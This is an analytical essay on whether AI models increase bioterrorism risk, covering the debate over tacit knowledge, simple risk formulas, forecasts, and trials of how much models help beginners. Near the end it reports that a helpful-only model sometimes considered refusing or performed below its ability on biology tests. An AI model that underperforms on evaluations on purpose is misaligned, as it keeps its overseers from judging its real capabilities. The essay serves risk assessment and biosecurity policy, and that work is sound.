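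The three beginners in the Nth Country Experiment succeeded without anyone to teach them, but they only had to produce a design on paper. Turning a design into a working weapon takes many other skills, so their success is not a counterexample. The first American team also underestimated this work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that their research does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

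Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks skill matters even more for biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she examined the former American and Soviet programmes and found that having the right information and experts was not enough for success. In one Soviet case, a Russian institute developed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make it work. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and even then it took three more years to adapt the process to the new site. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original weapon.

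Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, explains why instructions leave so much out. Some skills are unconscious, so an expert could not write them down. Other knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. In a secret programme, the precautions that keep the work hidden also stop members from learning from each other. She says people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let unskilled people make biological weapons, and that they keep making the same mistake about which part is difficult.

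Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for RAND, an American research institute. They argue that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier has given people who assess AI models a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed the complicated chemistry needed for a bomb. From this and other examples, they identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, which they think a language model can put into words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a biological task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

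Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to arguments like this that a beginner can't tell when a model has made a serious mistake, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the necessary manual skill. The first reply is likely to become weaker as models make fewer mistakes. The second seems better, because it would still apply to a model that was always right. Brent and McKelvey showed that models could produce good instructions, but not that beginners could follow them, which only a trial with beginners could show.

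However, tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than it seems. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions but most children learn with practice. People can acquire tacit knowledge on their own if they have enough time and can see what they are doing wrong. The Norwegian's success is an example, though his case doesn't show how many others tried something similar and gave up. So the need for skill probably mainly delays attackers, which gives the police longer to notice them and gives the attackers more chances to lose heart or have an accident. If people could use an AI model to find out what they were doing wrong, that might shorten the delay without removing it.

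Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mostly from programmes that needed many specialists to work together. This is a good reason to think that the biological weapons that states have built were not simple recipes. But a simple recipe, if one exists, would by definition not require such teamwork.

### Cheaper biology

The need for skill may have fallen slowly, but the cost of some tools has fallen extremely fast. The first draft of the human genome, published in about 2001, came from a $3 billion international project. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, points out that twenty years later, reading a person's genome cost less than $1,000. That is at least a three-million-fold fall. Scientists can now also make genes, and even simple genomes, from scratch. Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and his co-author, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, contrast nuclear weapons, which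 require conspicuous special equipment, with biotechnology, which uses small-scale equipment with many innocent purposes and which some people now take up as a hobby.

These figures are easy to misread, because the price of reading DNA is one cost among many and was not usually the reason biological weapons programmes failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that cheaper tools do little for people who lack the skill to use them. George Mason University (2024), summarising her work, notes that new tools also create problems that take new expertise to solve.

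New capabilities also tend to reach large, well-resourced groups first. In 2001 sequencing a human genome took a very large, well-funded team, and individuals couldn't afford it until years later. A delay like this could give governments time to prepare defences. It also means the first groups able to do something new are often the ones with most to lose from misusing it. Rees and Pinker think governments, and even terrorist groups with specific aims, will always be inhibited from releasing a biological weapon because nobody can predict where it will spread. They worry more about a deranged loner with expert training who does not care who gets infected. Aum is an exception, since it was large and rich but still wanted mass death. The delay protects people only if somebody uses it to build defences, and if it isn't getting shorter.

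In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is worth this risk. He compares the historical benefits of research to health and income with the harm that engineered viruses might do. He expects science to let a wider range of governments and private groups create such viruses, and models this as a sudden jump in the yearly risk, which he calls the time of perils. The order of discovery matters a great deal in his account, because a donor who speeds up science might give terrorists new capabilities before defences are ready.

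He relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants to estimate the size of the danger. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were specialists. In one question, they estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people today, within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.25 per cent by 2030 and 4 per cent by 2100, while the median specialist put it at 1.22 per cent and 10.25 per cent. Superforecasters thought a natural pandemic of that size was twice as likely as an engineered one by 2030, but slightly less likely by 2100.

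Clancy finds that the benefits of science outweigh the harm unless new dangers raise the world's yearly death rate by roughly 0.15 percentage points, and the forecasts are well below that. The answer becomes much less clear once he includes the chance that a catastrophe ends civilisation. His estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is about 140 times higher when he uses the specialists' forecasts than when he uses the superforecasters'. He regards these forecasts as the best available, and they probably are, but such a large disagreement suggests that nobody has much evidence about the worst cases.

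### Predictions that came with a date

Some people have made predictions precise enough to check. Bill Joy's predictions from 2000 were partly about machines that did not arrive when he expected. In 2008 a US government commission on weapons of mass destruction expected a terrorist attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No biological attack caused mass casualties by that date. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) connects the commission's forecast to the standard account of the danger, in which simpler techniques and widely available organisms make an attack easy. Adalja says he had given this account in countless lectures.

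In the best-known prediction, Rees bet on a public website that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Rees, who said he fervently hoped to lose, reasoned that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster.

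Pinker took the bet in 2017, with the loser to pay $400 to charity. He argued that the odds are against any extreme, specific event that has never happened before. He said that few people want senseless destruction, and even fewer of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees thought this missed the point about rare events, because years of gradual improvement do not help much if a single disaster can undo them.

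Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet did not cover natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they settled on a rule. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that they took the rule from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

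No agency on the list had said so when Ridley wrote about the bet in December 2024, and Pinker was already referring to "my winning the bet". Ridley thought the wrong man was about to win, because the agencies had avoided the question. Pinker told Ridley he put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent, and Rees also thought a leak had become more likely. Six months after the deadline, an expert panel of the WHO (2025) judged that the available evidence pointed towards an animal source. It could not rule out a leak, partly because China had not supplied the information it needed. So Pinker won under the rule they chose, but scientists have not settled whether there was a leak.

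Proof of a leak would have shown that professionals in a well-equipped laboratory could cause a catastrophe by accident. That is a serious danger, but it differs from the one Rees described, so the proof would not have confirmed his reasoning. His expectation that by 2020 millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophe looks wrong, or at least nobody has shown that they can.

Eighteen years without an attack that killed a million people are evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but they don't show whether the risk was small or negligible. If the chance of such an attack had been 10 per cent each year, there would have been only a 15 per cent chance of getting through those years without one. With a yearly chance of 3 per cent, the chance of getting through would have been 58 per cent.

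### Which barriers have held

Secrecy has been the weakest barrier to making these weapons. Physicists could already design a nuclear weapon from public sources in the 1960s, and much more research is public now. The strongest barrier has been the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and better AI models would not obviously change that, because somebody still has to produce it. Biological weapons have never had an equivalent barrier, so protection against them has depended more on the skill and organisation needed to make them and on how few people want to cause a massacre. More than 100 specialists met in California in April 2026 to discuss these dangers. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, also expect AI to affect nuclear and biological threats differently.

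The need for skill has remained a barrier so far, but the past is a poorer guide to this barrier than to any of the others. Aum's scientists had no patient expert to ask when an experiment failed, and neither did the factory in Kazakhstan until the institute sent its own people. An AI model might now do part of that expert's job, and researchers can measure whether it can do enough to matter.

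## How much does the risk grow as more people become able to follow one?

If AI models or anything else reduced the skill that an attack requires, more people would be able to carry one out. A short calculation shows how the risk would grow. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

people able × fraction of them who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Call this rate *r*. To turn it into a probability, start with the chance that nothing happens. If *N* people are able, and each has the same small chance *q* of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, then *r* = *Nq*. The chance that none of them succeeds in *t* years is (1 − *q*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>, which is almost exactly *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> when *q* is small. The chance of at least one success is therefore

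1 − *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people can follow a recipe, each has a one in ten million chance of trying it in a given year, and 10 per cent of attempts succeed. That gives an average of one attempt every ten years and one success every hundred years, so the chance of at least one success in a decade is about 9.5 per cent. If the recipe becomes easier, so that 100 million people can follow it, and nothing else changes, there will be an average of ten attempts and one success a year. The chance of at least one success in a single year is then about 63 per cent.

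A hundredfold cut in the success rate, from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, would bring the risk back to 9.5 per cent over a decade. There would still be ten attempts a year, but almost all would fail. A hundredfold cut in the fraction who try would lower the risk by the same amount. Because the three numbers multiply, a tenfold rise in each would raise the rate of successful attempts a thousandfold.

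As long as the risk of a successful attack is small, doubling the number of people who can follow a recipe roughly doubles it. Once at least one success is nearly certain, that probability can't rise much further, but the expected number of successes keeps growing. This growth matters in Bostrom's case of very easy nukes, in which devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks. If five billion adults could each destroy a city, and one in ten million tried each year, there would be 500 attempts a year.

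Bostrom argues that the existence of enough attackers "almost follows from the law of large numbers". Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to carry out a mass-casualty attack, whether from hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain people who do. But the law doesn't determine how small that chance is. If it were one in a trillion each year, a world of eight billion people would see an average of one attempt about every 125 years.

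### How long would a civilisation last?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos used almost the same calculation to ask why astronomers have found no other civilisations. If *E* people or groups have the means to end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of using them in a given year, the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>. The median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

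For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median survival of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of starting a civilisation-ending war could be no more than 0.035 per cent. If a million people had the means to end civilisation, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be less than one in a billion. Sotos doubts that human nature allows odds that low. His *P* includes accidents and incompetence as well as malice.

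To estimate *E* for some future biological technique, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic methods. He found more than 1.5 million over eight years, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. With 180,000 people, his formula gives a median of a little under 40 years if *P* is one in ten million, and nearly 4,000 years if *P* is one in a billion. He has no data on *P*, so we can't tell from the formula which is closer to the truth. The count estimates how many people might have the skill if such a technique existed, but it isn't evidence that one does.

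Sotos assumes that the weapon always works, that its first use ends civilisation, that people act independently, and that *E* and *P* never change. He acknowledges that the last assumption is unrealistic. If *E* grew by just 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190. Defences might instead reduce *E* to zero, and the danger would then last only until they arrived. At a rate of 0.01 a year, a five-year gap before defences arrived would carry a risk of about 5 per cent. Sotos expects new kinds of attack to keep opening new gaps, but admits that this part of his argument is speculative.

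The assumption about first use also matters a great deal. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing something that kills about half the population. That means roughly a thousand attacks a year at the start, yet humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people, probably because a smaller population contains fewer attackers and has time to grow back. Even so, civilisation as we know it would presumably have ended almost at once.

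When *P* is uncertain, a forecaster who uses a single average rate of successful attacks will overstate the long-run risk if the true rate could be very low. Suppose the rate is either 0.001 a year or 0.1 a year, and the two are equally likely. Putting the average into the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 years. Calculating the chance for each rate and then averaging the results gives 52 per cent, because a success is unlikely at the lower rate.

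### Why shorter recipes favour weaker attackers

Sotos treats everyone who has the means as equally capable. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) ask instead whether a few powerful actors, such as governments, are more dangerous than many weak ones. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, and an actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

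They find that if an attack happens, the attacker is probably powerful, even though there are far more weak actors. When an attack takes fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance of passing any step, a million weak ones each have a 10 per cent chance, and everyone tries once.

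| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by strong actors | Expected successes by weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10,000 |

A simple recipe is, more or less, a short chain of steps. Shortening the chain from ten steps to two only about doubles strong actors' successes, but it multiplies weak actors' successes by a hundred million. This is why people who worry about simple recipes think so much about loners, while states have run history's large weapons programmes.

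When some steps are harder than others, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. If weak actors in the two-step chain had a one in a million chance at one of the steps, their expected successes would fall from 10,000 to 0.1. Help with the easy steps would then make little difference. Montague (2023) interprets the paper to mean that biohackers and disgruntled students make up most of the danger, but in the model this is true only when the chain is short enough. He also notes that a single very difficult step could overturn that conclusion.

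Nelson has since warned against focusing too narrowly on loners. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They welcome AI companies' preparations for pandemics but think the field pays too little attention to states and organised terrorist groups. Their view is consistent with the model as long as the known methods still have many steps.

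The steps in a real attack are probably not independent either. Someone who manages a difficult technical step is likely to be unusually capable or determined, and so is more likely than average to manage the next one. If 10 per cent of people can pass each of two steps, independence implies that 1 per cent can pass both, but the figure could be as high as 10 per cent if the same people pass each time. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make an attack look much less likely than it is.

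### Putting estimates into the formula

The most detailed attempt to use real estimates is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. Righetti considers lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people. He divides the people who could afford to try into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. He then estimates how many could succeed technically, how many would try, and how often an attack would spread.

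His central estimate is that 89,000 people are able to do this today, and that the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent. He then imagines an AI system that raises science graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning. Before any safeguards, the number of people able to do this rises to 981,000 and the yearly chance to 1.05 per cent. The risk over a decade rises from 1.5 per cent to about 10 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages over many years, most with no attack and a few with a terrible one.

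In this scenario, the number of people able to follow a recipe grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. He does assume that people in those groups become twice as willing once success looks more likely. In the model, increasing both ability and willingness raises the risk far more than increasing either alone.

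Even in the AI scenario, the attack is far from a simple recipe, since fewer than one in 200 of the people Righetti counts could carry it out. If all 220 million could, and his present estimates of willingness stayed the same, there would be between two and three attempts a year. He estimates that one attack in five spreads, so an epidemic would follow about every two years. Righetti does not make this calculation, and it applies his numbers well beyond the case he designed them for. But it suggests that a method almost anyone could follow would be very dangerous even if hardly anyone wanted to use it.

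Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the yearly risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which is close to his, but they had seen his reasoning first. Some gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. Righetti's own range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to almost 13 per cent a year.

### Are capable people less likely to want to?

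Amodei thinks that the ability to kill many people and the wish to do it may be negatively correlated. Someone with the skill to cause a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. People like that seldom want to murder strangers for no personal benefit. He fears that AI would break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of an expert.

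If he is right, the risk could grow faster than the number of capable people. Imagine a population of 100 million that contains a million capable people and 100 who would attempt a massacre if they could. If capability and willingness were unrelated, about one person would have both. If capable people were only a tenth as likely as the average person to be willing, the expected number would be 0.1. If everyone then became capable, all 100 willing people could act. A hundredfold increase in capable people would have produced a thousandfold increase in the expected number who are both capable and willing.

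Righetti assumes the opposite, that people with more training are more likely to attempt an attack. He estimates that each year about 0.3 in a million people with biology doctorates would try, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates and 0.01 in a million others. He argues that experts are more likely to think of such an attack and to believe it would work. By his estimates, the most highly trained group is by far the smallest but accounts for most of the expected attacks.

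These views are compatible, because Amodei is talking about who wants to kill, while Righetti is estimating who would attempt one particular method. Malice could be rarer among experts even if they make most of the attempts, because everyone else sees little point in trying. Amodei argues similarly about evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. If an attack takes great skill, those who succeed will be skilled, however skill and malice are correlated in the whole population. He contrasts this with school shootings, which need little skill. So a record of who has tried difficult methods could lead us to badly underestimate how many people would try an easy one.

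### Patience and interest

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that few attackers might want to use a model even if it could help them. Most violent loners are disturbed people who may lack the patience for months of work, even with a model's guidance. They might also dislike a weapon that could infect them, doesn't suit military-style fantasies and can't easily be aimed at chosen victims.

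Righetti's estimates give some support to the point about patience, because they suggest that many plotters would give up. From past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, he concludes that the number of attackers still working roughly halves each time the effort doubles. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Of attackers who put in a month, about 32 per cent would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year.

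This protects people much better against difficult methods than against simple ones. Righetti estimates that about twelve times as many attackers would finish if the work took a month instead of a year. The objection about interest is harder to dismiss, because making a method easier does not make it more attractive to someone who wants a different kind of violence.

Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were, and a very rare motive only has to appear once. He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he is concerned about the total risk over several years and millions of people, which is also how the formula treats it.

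### Imitation and warning

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but violence often spreads by imitation. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, without any new technology to explain the change. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would make the idea familiar everywhere. Righetti cites jihadist attacks in the West, which rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. He also mentions evidence that Covid-19 did not make the Islamic State or al-Qaeda noticeably more interested in biological weapons, so a prominent example doesn't always produce imitators.

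Imitation makes attacks cluster. If the long-run average stayed the same, more years would have no attacks and a few would have several. The chance of at least one attack in a given year would then be lower than the formula gives, but several attacks close together could overwhelm hospitals and police.

Failed attempts could also give governments time to respond. If 10 per cent of attempts succeed, independently of each other, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least five fail before the first success. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is more than 99 per cent. Measures that make success less likely would therefore also tend to provide more warning, if somebody notices the failures. In Sotos's model, the first successful attempt ends the civilisation, so the warning can help only before then. Response time matters more for attacks that kill thousands or millions but leave a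 society able to learn from them.

### How many people would try?

The fraction of people who would try is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a database of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 lists only 38 involving biological weapons, or about one in 5,000. That could mean that very few people want to use them, or that many want to but don't expect to succeed. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits, and predicts that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated if the means were widely available.

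Righetti used several methods to estimate the rate of attempts among science graduates. He got about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from past cases and about 0.1 from a comparison with plots to kill American presidents. Answers to his survey ran as high as 100 per million, though he suspected some people had misread the question. He settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For one poison, some specialists told him the true number of people intending to use it in the United States was probably more than 30 times the public figure.

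If estimates of this fraction vary a hundredfold, estimates of the expected number of attacks vary at least as much, so the formula is more useful for comparisons than for forecasts. If willingness stays the same, making ten times as many people able to carry out an attack raises the rate of attacks tenfold, whether the fraction is one in a million or one in a billion. Researchers can't run a trial to find out how many people would attempt mass murder if it were easy, but they can test how much an AI model improves a beginner's chance of success.

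## Do AI models make difficult instructions easier to follow?

To measure uplift, researchers assign the same tasks to two groups, one with an AI model and the internet and the other with only the internet. Because they can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, they choose harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, or ask for written answers and plans that nobody carries out.

The results so far depend heavily on the kind of work. Models have made beginners several times better at answering written questions. In the one large laboratory trial, beginners with models were no more likely to finish the tasks than beginners without them, although the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help.

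The first trials found little benefit from using language models. Christopher Mouton and his colleagues at RAND reported in 2024 that people planning an imaginary biological attack did about as well with the internet alone as with a language model. That same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Companies replaced those models long ago, so these results are mostly useful as a starting point.

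### Written questions

By the middle of 2025, models were giving beginners much more help with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer exercises. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Participants with access to models could consult several leading ones and compare their answers. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, did the computer exercises either with models or with only the internet.

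Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for participants without models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as an odds ratio, and the percentages fit that label better. Going from 5 to 17 per cent roughly quadruples the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), but multiplies accuracy by only about three and a half. The gain is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

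On the remaining set, people without models scored 58 per cent and those with models scored 53 per cent. Everyone had received the key research paper in advance, so the models may have had less to add. The organisers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and beginners with models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical problems, beginners scored 5 per cent with the internet and 28 per cent with models, while the experts scored 22 per cent. This comparison may slightly overstate the beginners' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and some of the beginners had experience testing language models.

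Models working alone often did better than beginners using them. On one set, people with models scored 25 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. They probably rejected a fair number of correct answers. Participants were also overconfident. When people with models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people without models.

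### At the laboratory bench

Laboratory trials are rarer, because they need equipment, supervision and many people's time. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Each attempted a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five who could use both OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

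If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports three successes in the internet group but describes only two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot, and argue that such trials should focus on recording how people use models, since few will be large enough for statistical tests. While preparing their trial, they found that a version of ChatGPT with video and sound often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

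*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. Its 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them access to any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which volunteers had used a model.

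The volunteers received goals for five tasks but no instructions. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance: the number of people who completed the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them, compared with five without models.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
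| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners and forecasters overestimated both how many beginners would finish and how much the AI models would help them. This is a reason for caution about expert guesses of uplift, including those used in risk models.

Some of the other results were more favourable to AI. People with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and on one of these the difference (69 per cent against 55) fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked progress at 22 points in the work, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start and keep going, but not to have helped more of them finish in the time available.

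### What a wide interval means

Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that a beginner with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A 95 per cent credible interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions of the analysis. A value of 1 would mean that models make no difference. This interval runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many, so models could hinder people slightly, have no effect or help substantially. In the same analysis, the probability that they help at least somewhat is about 85 per cent.

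The trial's result was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that models don't help, though people sometimes report it that way. Only nine people completed the central tasks, which makes a difference between the two groups hard to detect. According to Hong and colleagues, if models had doubled the odds of completing those tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

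The trial gives better evidence against very large effects. If models had made beginners ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, these results would be hard to explain. The trial also provides a rough check on Luca Righetti's model of bioterrorism risk, in which a hypothetical AI system raises science graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points. (Righetti also co-authored the trial.) Adding 10 points to the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate would multiply it by about 2.5. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not support an increase of that size from the models of mid-2025, but does not quite rule it out.

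Modest help could matter more in a job with many steps. Someone who was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of five independent steps would be almost six times as likely to complete all five. The trial does not show that gains compound in this way, since its estimate for the three central tasks was only 1.32. But the trial was too small to show whether they do, and steps in real work are seldom independent.

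### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

Zhang and Hong tested many of the same models in the same year, so better models can't explain why only one trial found a large benefit. The results differ partly because a written test requires only the right answer, while laboratory work also requires the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main barrier. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

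Test questions are also easier for a model to answer than a beginner's questions, because an expert has usually chosen the relevant facts and put them in the right technical terms. Beginners have to notice for themselves what has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect details, which a beginner would have trouble spotting. Volunteers who used the models more were no more likely to succeed on the only task with enough successes to check.

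Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, volunteers with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while volunteers without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

The trial could understate how much models help experienced users. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. In other ways the trial was easier than a real project would be. The laboratory was already set up and stocked, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. So the success rates don't measure a beginner's chance of being able to do something dangerous, even if the comparison between the groups is fair.

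### How refusals hide ability

A model that refuses to answer a test question normally gets no marks, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much this can affect scores. OpenAI marked three biology tests twice, first counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as wrong, then as right.

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Expert benchmark |
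|---|---|---|---|
| 60 multiple-choice questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| 156 short-answer questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Open-ended questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |

On the multiple-choice test, whether GPT-6 Astra scores above or below the experts depends on how refusals are marked. The percentages imply that it answered 38 questions correctly, got six wrong and declined 16. The 90 per cent figure counts all 16 refusals as correct, so it is an upper limit; the model might have got some of them wrong. If it had done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered, it would have scored about 86 per cent, still above the experts. On the other two tests, GPT-6 Astra beats the benchmark for short answers and misses it for open-ended ones, however refusals are marked.

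Developers can largely avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which is the same model without its safeguards. But in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing, or did worse than it could have, on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

Scores without refusals are the better guide to what someone who stole the model could get from it, while scores with refusals are closer to what an ordinary user gets, as long as the safeguards work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure is worrying, but it is based on what participants chose to mention. Test questions are also less obviously dangerous than a request for help with a weapon, so a model that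 answers them might still refuse the request.

Testers can also miss a model's abilities by giving it too little time or computing power. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem with a test in which Anthropic compared a later model with human specialists. (CB stands for chemical and biological.) It estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends that Anthropic show how the score changes when the model gets more.

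### What newer models have overtaken

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has developed several of the tests that AI companies use, and scores on them roughly show the trend. Experts average about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, scored 57 per cent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58 per cent in September, the highest SecureBio had seen. These figures are not fully comparable, because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation.

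The scores have barely moved since April. That might mean the models' knowledge has stopped improving quickly, or only that this test no longer distinguishes well between the best models. In SecureBio's other tests, GPT-6 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on one knowledge test (65.9 per cent against 66.5) and worse on another (61.6 against 67.6). But on a set of longer computer-based tasks that a model does by itself, the score rose from 69 to 83 per cent. Knowledge tests may therefore miss much of the recent progress, which is in what models can do without supervision.

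In the trial of written questions, Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with mid-2025 models could slightly outscore experts on the virology test. That result now looks out of date, because a current model working alone scores more than twice the experts' average. On questions like these, a beginner may now add little to the model's answer or even make it worse.

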